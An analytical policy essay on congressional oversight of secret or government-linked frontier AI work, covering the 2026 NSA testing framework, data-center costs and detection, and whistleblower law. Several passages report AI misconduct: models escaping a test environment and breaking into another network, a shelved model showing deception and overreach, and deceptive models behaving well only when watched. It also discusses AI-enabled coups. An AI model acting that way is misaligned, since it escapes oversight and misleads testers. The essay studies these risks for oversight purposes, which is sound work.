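David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, made what is probably the most extreme claim about a technology program hidden from Congress. In July 2023 he told a House subcommittee under oath that the government had for decades run a program to recover crashed craft of nonhuman origin and copy their technology. He had not seen the craft himself. He said he had interviewed more than 40 people over four years and that officials had refused him access to the program.

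Some of the details resembled those of real secret programs. Grusch said the work was beyond congressional oversight and that officials had diverted money meant for other purposes. He also agreed with a congressman's suggestion that companies were overcharging the government and putting the extra money into the program through research they conduct on their own account.

Grusch had used the official channels. His lawyers said the intelligence inspector general found it urgent and credible that officials had concealed information from Congress, as Grusch claimed. By law, a complaint need only appear credible after a 14-day review, though supporters often cite the finding as confirmation. In September 2023 the inspector general told members of Congress that his office had not audited or investigated the alleged programs.

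Congress had already ordered the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates unexplained sightings, to conduct a historical review. Congress had also allowed people to tell AARO about such programs despite their secrecy agreements. In March 2024 AARO reported that it had found no evidence of alien technology and no sign that officials had improperly withheld information about it from Congress.

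AARO concluded that some of its witnesses had misunderstood real secret programs that had nothing to do with aliens. Others had heard about Kona Blue, a special access program that supporters proposed to the Department of Homeland Security for studying any alien craft the government might have. The department rejected it, and it never received any craft. AARO also found that officials had expanded an intelligence program in 2021, without sufficient justification, to protect work on copying such craft. It had no alien craft either and later closed. AARO attributed some public sightings to secret aircraft such as the U-2.

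Critics objected that AARO belongs to the department it was investigating and that it relied partly on denials from officials and company executives. Christopher Mellon, a former Pentagon intelligence official, published a long list of what he considered errors and omissions. AARO never interviewed Grusch and said he had declined several invitations.

In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon had itself spread some of the UFO stories. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel had given a bar owner near Area 51 fake photographs of flying saucers to distract attention from stealth aircraft. For decades, some new commanders of secret Air Force programs had also received a false briefing about captured alien technology, apparently as a hazing ritual. AARO knew of this but left it out of its 2024 report.

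This supports the critics' complaint that the report was incomplete, but it weakens Grusch's claim, because honest witnesses could have repeated a story their superiors had invented. Nobody has publicly produced a craft, a contract or a budget record to support the claim. Still, members of Congress who wanted to check it had to rely largely on an office inside the Pentagon, and they would have faced the same difficulty in checking a claim about an ordinary hidden program.

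### AI company staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that develop frontier models from punishing some employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

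The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who saw something alarming would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

The act does not provide a route for disclosing classified information, and a state law cannot authorize anyone to show classified documents to a state official. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so the act gives little help to an employee who thinks a secret military use of a model is dangerous but legal.

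The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with members of both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, dangers to public safety or national security, or security failures that could let someone steal AI technology. They could report to Congress or regulators and eventually sue over a reprisal. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025. As introduced, it did not create a procedure for classified disclosures either.

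An AI company employee on a classified project would therefore rely mainly on the older laws, and the contract would determine which one applied. An employee on a Pentagon contract might be able to sue over a reprisal, while one on an intelligence agency contract would fall under the 1998 procedure, which has weaker protections. Neither law would apply if the company was secretly developing a model with its own money and had no government contract.

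## What Congress is told about government work with frontier AI

The US government gets most of its frontier AI from private companies. It buys access to their models, runs some of them on classified networks and tests new ones before their public release. Members of Congress know the outline of all three. But the testing expanded quickly in 2026, and several senators have had to publicly ask the administration for basic facts about it.

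### Contracts and classified networks

Contracts are the most visible part of the government's work with frontier AI, especially the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some earlier arrangements were also public. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. That June Anthropic announced versions of its model Claude for agencies that handle classified information.

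The terms of this work became a political issue in 2026. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract for classified systems, and OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. The administration has fought in court since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

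A legislator can learn from all this who the suppliers are and the most the Pentagon might pay them under the 2025 contracts, but not whether analysts are using a model to summarize reports or to choose targets. Members of the defense and intelligence committees can ask about that in closed session and may have had good answers, but outsiders would not know.

### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute. The center published information about the models' capabilities, which any member of Congress could read. In June 2026 officials told the center to pause its public reports, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo relayed.

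By then President Trump had given the NSA a leading role. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold to be "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first.

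Trump said he did not intend to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one unless an existing law authorized it or Congress passed a new one.

The order gives Congress no role. It requires the agencies to consult various officials, all of them in the executive branch, and does not require a report to any committee. Trump did not need to ask Congress for money either, because the companies supply the models and the agencies can presumably test them with staff and computers that Congress has already paid for. The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is the cost of publishing it, which the Pentagon pays. In 1944 officials briefed congressional leaders because the atomic bomb project needed more money than it had, but a testing program is unlikely to need more than its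 existing funds.

### Two models withdrawn

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

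The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic senators sent to the administration on August 3, describes what happened next. The department and the company negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the controls ended on June 30. The department had cited a national security concern without saying what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

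Also on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that these steps together amount to licensing in practice. A company that has just seen the government force a competitor's products off the market is unlikely to treat a request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

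Conner is a harsh critic of Trump, but VandeHei, who mostly approves, describes something similar in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

However, a license is a legal requirement, and it is not publicly known what would happen to a developer that ignored the framework. In VandeHei's own example, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether they all did. "Licensing in practice" therefore fits the release of GPT-5.6 better than the research inside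 the companies.

Those conversations about encryption began in the summer and stayed secret for months. VandeHei does not say whether anyone told Congress. The intelligence committees exist to hear about this kind of discovery, so a private briefing is plausible, but no one has publicly confirmed one.

### What legislators have received

On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time, but did not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Senators were still asking about the document in August.

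The five senators asked in their letter how officials decide that a model is too risky, which laws they rely on, which agencies make the decisions and whether officials had informally told companies to change their models. They argued that the executive branch must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

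Two of the signers held posts that normally give unusual access to secrets. Mark Warner was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which made him a member of the Gang of Eight. Chris Coons was the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, whose leaders learn about waived programs. If they did not know which agencies were judging the models, probably few others in Congress did.

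But the letter is weaker evidence than it may seem, because senators sometimes ask in public for information they have already heard in private so they can discuss it freely. Warner and Coons may have known more than their questions suggest.

It is also unclear whether the senators got an answer. In October two Democratic senators were asking about the industry's influence on the still-unreleased framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Some Republicans wanted more oversight too. Senator Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for it in September (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). In October Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in calling for more rigorous testing (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*,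 2026).

In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and on September 1 it sued for the documents (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out that a government program called GOLD EAGLE depended on legal protections due to expire on September 30, and that Congress was then debating them.

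The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. But in November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

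That refusal applied to a nonprofit. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize officials to withhold anything from Congress, so a committee could demand the framework and issue a subpoena if necessary. But a subpoena usually needs the majority's support, and all five signers of the August letter were in the minority. Members could ask the companies instead, but under the executive order of November 20, a contractor that fails to tell the White House about such a request may lose its contracts.

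| Activity | What is publicly known | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Pentagon contracts | The four companies and the maximum payments | Most classified uses and what the Pentagon has spent on them |
| Commerce Department testing | That companies take part voluntarily | Results withheld since June 2026 |
| NSA testing | Who decides which models are covered | The threshold, the companies taking part and the models rejected |
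| June 2026 export controls | The models affected and the dates | The full evidence and how officials weighed it |

Officials have withheld even some basic facts. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Axios reported that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

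### What the law requires officials to report

The general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" covers intelligence activities. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but its lawyers could argue that testing a company's product is cybersecurity work and falls outside this duty. The argument would be plausible, since the Justice Department used a narrow reading of "intelligence activity" to withhold the Ukraine complaint in 2019. The defense committees also oversee the NSA, because it is part of the Pentagon. If officials placed an AI project in a special access program, the notice rules for those programs would apply.

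How much Congress learns also depends on who supervises the work. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Clayton answers to the intelligence committees in his main job. But officials also asked staff at the Commerce Department center to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Congress usually has more trouble getting testimony from White House staff than from department staff.

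Congress has added several reporting duties that mention AI or autonomous weapons:

- The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
- The act for 2026 created a Pentagon committee to study the most advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities generally. Its findings are due to the defense committees by January 31, 2027.
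- The intelligence authorization act passed with it told the NSA to work out how to protect advanced AI from theft and report to the intelligence committees.

These four reporting duties apply on set dates, when a policy changes, or when a weapon is approved. None is triggered when an agency starts training a model or when a model fails a safety test. The Pentagon could therefore comply with all four without telling a committee about a dangerous test result, unless another rule applied or someone chose to mention it.

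The senators' letter describes one such result from July, when OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. The June executive order did not require OpenAI or any agency to tell Congress. By contrast, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, so OpenAI may have to report this one to the state.

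Some pending bills would give legislators more information, but mostly about companies. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March 2026, would make developers of the largest models publicly disclose certain facts about how they train those models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). These disclosures might help members of Congress question an agency about a model it had bought, but not help them find out that the agency was using it. The proposed federal whistleblower law would let AI companies' employees take some concerns directly to Congress.

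### Whether the government trains its own frontier model

Good public evidence shows that the US government buys and tests frontier models, but the contracts and the 2026 framework do not show it training one itself. This is only weak evidence that no such program exists, because a training program could be unacknowledged.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. It defined this as AI at least as good as humans at all kinds of thinking. The commission wanted Congress to fund the program and give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the program's supplies its highest priority rating, much as Groves's staff had used wartime priorities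 to obtain scarce goods.

Although the program was named after the Manhattan Project, the commission proposed that Congress vote on it at the start, which Congress had not done in the 1940s. Multiyear contracts would have given members fewer chances to reconsider. No publicly acknowledged program of that kind followed.

The closest public equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to use government data and supercomputers to train AI models for science. These may not be frontier models, since a model can be very good at predicting how materials behave without being able to do much else. The order requires the secretary of energy to report every year on the capabilities and results of the mission's computing platform, but to the President rather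 than to Congress.

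## Could a classified frontier AI program be hidden from Congress?

The answer depends on who does the work. The government could build and run its own program, as it did at Oak Ridge. It could pay a company to train or adapt a model under a classified contract. Or a company could develop a model with its own money and tell only a few officials about it.

Officials would struggle to hide a government data center as large as the biggest private ones, though they might disguise its purpose. The other two forms of program need no new buildings. In all three, the model's behavior in safety tests would be the easiest thing to hide from Congress.

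### What a government program would cost

The largest AI data center that outside researchers have mapped is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power and cost of such sites from satellite images and public records. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that by October 2026 the site had cost $39.3 billion and had 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI.

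Computers account for most of the price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computing power: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities.

Electricity costs far less than building the site. If cooling and other overhead add 20%, and the site draws 70% of its capacity on average, it would use about 7.6 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the annual bill would be about $460 million, or just over 1% of what the site cost to build.

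Land clearing at New Carlisle began in February 2024, so the $39.3 billion averages about $15 billion a year. The table compares that with four yearly budgets.

| Budget | Total | Share that $15 billion would take |
|---|---:|---:|
| National Intelligence Program, 2025 | $73.3 billion | 20% |
| Military Intelligence Program, 2026 | $30.9 billion | 49% |
| Senate committee's defense bill, 2027 | $1,073 billion | 1.4% |
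| Amazon's planned capital spending, 2026 | About $220 billion | 7% |

The published intelligence totals come from ODNI and Newsroom America. The defense figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Fortune reported Amazon's plan in October 2026.

The committees that approve the national intelligence budget could not miss a project that took a fifth of it, but the public might. The request for the Military Intelligence Program rose by $16.4 billion for 2027, enough to pay for a year of construction at New Carlisle, with almost no explanation. Nothing suggests that the money is for AI, but the public could not tell from the published total if it were.

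The program would be easier to hide in the Pentagon's whole budget. The atomic bomb took roughly 1.1% of war spending in 1944, and a copy of New Carlisle would take 1.4% of the defense bill. Officials would have to tell appropriators something about it, as they did in 1945, but they could be vague.

A national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be too big to hide from Congress. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, 0.4%, would come to about $122 billion a year today, more than the $106.3 billion Congress gave all intelligence work in 2024. Such a project might use computing power equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average.

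A much smaller program is also possible. A 100-megawatt site would cost $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices and hold about 79,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's density. That much hardware could do about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations in a 100-day training run, by Berg and Ho's arithmetic. The largest known training run when they wrote, for xAI's Grok 3, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁶. So the site could probably train a model on the scale of the biggest ones of early 2025. Such a model would be well behind the frontier in late 2026, when the largest sites have around ten times as much computing power, although better training methods would narrow the gap.

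By law, the Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees before starting a special access program, though it might tell only their leaders the substance. The Department of Energy already runs large computers for weapons research and science, so the program's spending could easily be listed under an ordinary budget heading. Most members of Congress could lawfully be kept from knowing the program's purpose and cost.

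### How outsiders would notice it

Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The first clue often comes from a news report. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon sites in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. They found some Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

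Local records provide more detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the builder normally needs a permit, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. The researchers counted seven cooling towers in a photograph of one Google building in Omaha and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

Officials could avoid some of this by building on a military base, where the public cannot fly drones or read a county planning file. The Clean Air Act covers federal facilities, but it lets the President exempt them from many of its requirements for a year at a time. The President must report these exemptions to Congress every January, so members could learn that something was being built from an exemption meant to avoid a local permit.

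Private companies already disguise their building plans. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* describes applications that use names like "Project Nova" or call the development "Light Industrial". These names hide a project's purpose much as "Manhattan Engineer District" did, at least until construction begins.

Outsiders also miss a lot. Epoch AI estimated that in early December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out older and smaller sites, so the gap doesn't mean that owners have hidden the rest. But data centers below 100 megawatts are hard to find, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that they could add up to a significant amount. Even New Carlisle lacks one of the usual signs, cooling equipment outside its buildings. The Federation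 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reasonably treats satellite images as one check among several.

Chip purchases would be another clue, though perhaps a weaker one than people expect. The computers in a copy of New Carlisle would cost about $27 billion, or $10 billion a year. Berg and Ho projected that American spending on AI hardware would average around $230 billion a year, so the order would be about 4% of the total. The chipmaker's employees would know about the order, but investors probably would not notice it in the company's accounts.

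A program's researchers might be harder to hide than its chips. Physicists noticed which colleagues had left for Los Alamos, and AI researchers would notice similar departures. A government laboratory that hired a hundred leading AI researchers would take them from a few companies whose staff know one another, and some of those companies would try to hire them back. Nothing like wartime patriotism and press censorship would restrain those researchers or the reporters who cover them.

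### A classified contract inside a company

The government could avoid most of these traces by using a company's existing staff and buildings. People would know the data center existed, but most would assume it was used for commercial work.

The same chips can train a chatbot one month and a model for planning cyberattacks the next, and the building looks the same from above. The plants at Oak Ridge, by contrast, were useful for little except enriching uranium, so anyone who understood the machinery would have understood the project. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that one site can run many jobs at once or serve several users. Outsiders often don't know who the user is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a $9 billion site whose chips Google owns, but it lists Google DeepMind as the user and marks that entry "speculative."

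Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether training is taking place. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The public knows this because OpenAI announced it. Satellite images probably would not have shown a change, since the company could have used the same computers for something else.

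A contract would also be much cheaper than a new data center. If New Carlisle's $27 billion of computers last four years, 100 days of their use costs about $1.85 billion. The owner would charge more to cover the buildings, the power and a profit, but the government would still pay a small fraction of New Carlisle's $39.3 billion total cost. Adapting a finished model costs even less. The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts had a ceiling of $200 million each, about half of one percent of New Carlisle's cost. An agency could fit that sum under almost any research heading.

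Renting the whole site for a secret training run might cause shortages for the company's other customers. Renting a tenth of it probably wouldn't.

This kind of contract could therefore hide a program's purpose and cost very well. The program's existence would be harder to hide from the committees, because the agency has to record the contract somewhere and the reporting rules for secret programs would often apply. But committee members might see only a line for "AI services". They would need the company's test results to learn about the safety record, and the contract would probably allow the company to give those only to the agency.

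### An unreleased model that few officials know about

In the third form, the government spends nothing. A company trains a model with its own money, discovers that the model can do something alarming, and tells a few people at the NSA or the White House. This has already happened in part, with the mathematics that might help break encryption.

Congress has few ways of finding out about such a model. There is no appropriation to question, and the cost does not stand out in the company's ordinary research spending. It is also unclear whether the officials would have to tell the intelligence committees.

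A model may also be most useful to its developer before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organization Apollo Research, argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. It warns especially that a company could lose control of such a system, or gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release may be too late, because the model could be stolen, be misused by staff or act against its developer's wishes before then. Cars, by contrast, can be crash-tested before sale because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

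*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies publish information about the capabilities of models they deploy internally, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. This would help Congress, though a company could object that rivals would learn what was possible from a detailed list of capabilities.

California has gone further than Congress by passing the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. State officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before most US senators do.

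### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

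Several groups learned about the problem in turn. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a dangerous capability, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. This result may not have followed that route, since the framework deals mainly with capabilities. Then a newspaper found out, and anyone in Congress could read about it.

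If testers in a classified program found that a model was deceptive, their managers would presumably learn of it too, but the news might go no further. A manager could decide that the deception was an engineering problem to fix before the next review. If the work took place at a company, executives could not share the details with directors who lacked the right clearance, so the board might be unable to oversee the work. A tester who disagreed with the managers could go to an inspector general, but would be risking a career over a judgment about the model's character that other experts might dispute.

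A secret program would also have no release date for outsiders to notice it had missed, because nobody outside the program would be waiting for its model. OpenAI's customers were expecting a product, and the company would eventually have had to explain why it had not arrived. An agency might not even think of putting its model to use as a release, and could start using it for a few tasks while the engineers kept working on it.

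OpenAI's conduct does not prove that companies will be open about such results. It gave its explanation after the *Journal* had the story, and it is not publicly known whether it would have done so otherwise. But it had volunteered bad news before. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. When OpenAI released its next model in November, it also published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has sections on the model's use inside the company and on deception. A legislator can read that document and ask an expert about it, which Rockefeller could not do with what he heard about STELLARWIND.

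### Why deception makes outside checks more important

The managers of the A-12 aircraft program played down signs of a large overrun, but a Navy lawyer later found those signs. A model that deceives its testers could leave a program's managers with no such evidence. They might honestly tell a committee that the model had passed every test, because it had behaved well when it was likely to be watched. Questioning them under oath would not help, since they would believe what they were saying.

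A second team of testers can improve the odds of catching a deceptive model, but only if it uses different methods. Suppose, for illustration, that one team's tests catch 60% of deceptive models. An equally good second team with unrelated methods would catch 60% of the models the first team missed, bringing the total to 84%. If the second team simply repeats the first team's tests, a model that passed once will probably pass again, and the total will stay near 60%. For the same reason, a review by people who share the program's assumptions adds little.

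Compartmentalization makes useful outside checks harder to arrange. The program's managers would decide which outsiders got access and would probably choose people they already knew. Besides talking to the model, the outsiders would need records of how the developer had trained it and what it had done when engineers used it for ordinary work. A secret program would guard those records especially closely. Outside testers can be fooled too, so their approval should not be treated as conclusive, but they are less likely than insiders to have promised that the model would be ready by a certain date.

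### Who expects secret AI development, and who doubts it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state AI project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he argued that AI would become a decisive military technology and that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might help persuade them. He imagined the question being discussed in "backroom Congressional briefings", so he was predicting a project kept secret from China more than one hidden from everyone in Congress.

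*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for deeper government involvement, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" already penetrated the leading laboratories. If that is right, it is a reason for better security, but it also weakens the case for hiding a program from Congress. A foreign government could end up knowing more about the program than Congress does, as happened when Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

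Other writers worry more about secrecy inside companies. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, a fictional company keeps its best model for internal research. Only a small team, the company's leaders, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. The public first hears of a later, more dangerous model when a whistleblower leaks a memo to a newspaper, and members of Congress respond with subpoenas. In reality, a newspaper was also the first to report OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

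*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a worse possibility. It argues that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, perhaps with models secretly loyal to them. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. If AI could do their work, secrecy would be both easier to maintain and more dangerous. This argument depends on AI being able to replace many officials and soldiers, so it applies less to present models than to the future ones the paper predicts.

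The doubters mostly question whether the government would take over. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI may become essential to military competition but denies that a state takeover must follow. The government has depended on electricity, aircraft and the internet for defense without bringing those entire industries into a secret project. Events in 2026 have fit this view fairly well so far, since officials have tested, delayed and restricted private models without publicly taking over a laboratory.

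A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied that those industries had no single difficult step that a government could watch and control. AI has one in the enormous training cluster, as the bomb did in uranium enrichment. This is a good reason to think the government could control AI, but also a reason to think it could not easily hide its own cluster. Satellites and reporters can find an American cluster by the same features that let officials monitor a Chinese or private one.

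Rivalry also makes a program harder to hide. Competing companies track one another's staff, electricity and chips, and if the government secretly favored one, the others would have a motive to complain. Foreign governments have better satellites than Epoch AI does. The argument from scale and rivalry is convincing for a new giant data center, but much less so for secret work that uses a few hundred chips inside a publicly visible site, or for a test result that ten people have read.

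### Where the comparison with the atomic bomb fails

In 1942 no company was selling enriched uranium, so the Army had to pay for the factories, and the physicists had little reason to work on a bomb for anyone else. Today private companies employ most of the leading AI researchers, raise the money and own the computers. The largest sites in Epoch AI's data belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI, Oracle and Microsoft. The 96 sites it tracks have a total of 15.1 gigawatts of computing capacity, about twice what Berg and Ho thought a national project would need.

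A government that wanted a frontier model quickly would therefore be more likely to take over or rent existing computing capacity than to build new sites, as the Manhattan Project did in Tennessee. Berg and Ho estimated that combining the country's AI computing power under one organization would make the largest project four or five times bigger. This would require no new buildings, but it could not stay secret for long, because the companies' customers would lose the computers they were using.

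Once the United States used the bomb, officials could also no longer deny that the project existed, and Congress began to debate who should control it. An agency could use a secret AI model for years to find flaws in foreign software or sort through intercepted messages without revealing that the model existed. The people affected might never know that a model was involved.

Funding may be the most important difference for Congress. Stimson briefed Speaker Sam Rayburn because the bomb needed a new appropriation. Amazon could pay for a year of building at New Carlisle with about 7% of its annual capital spending, so it didn't need an appropriation.
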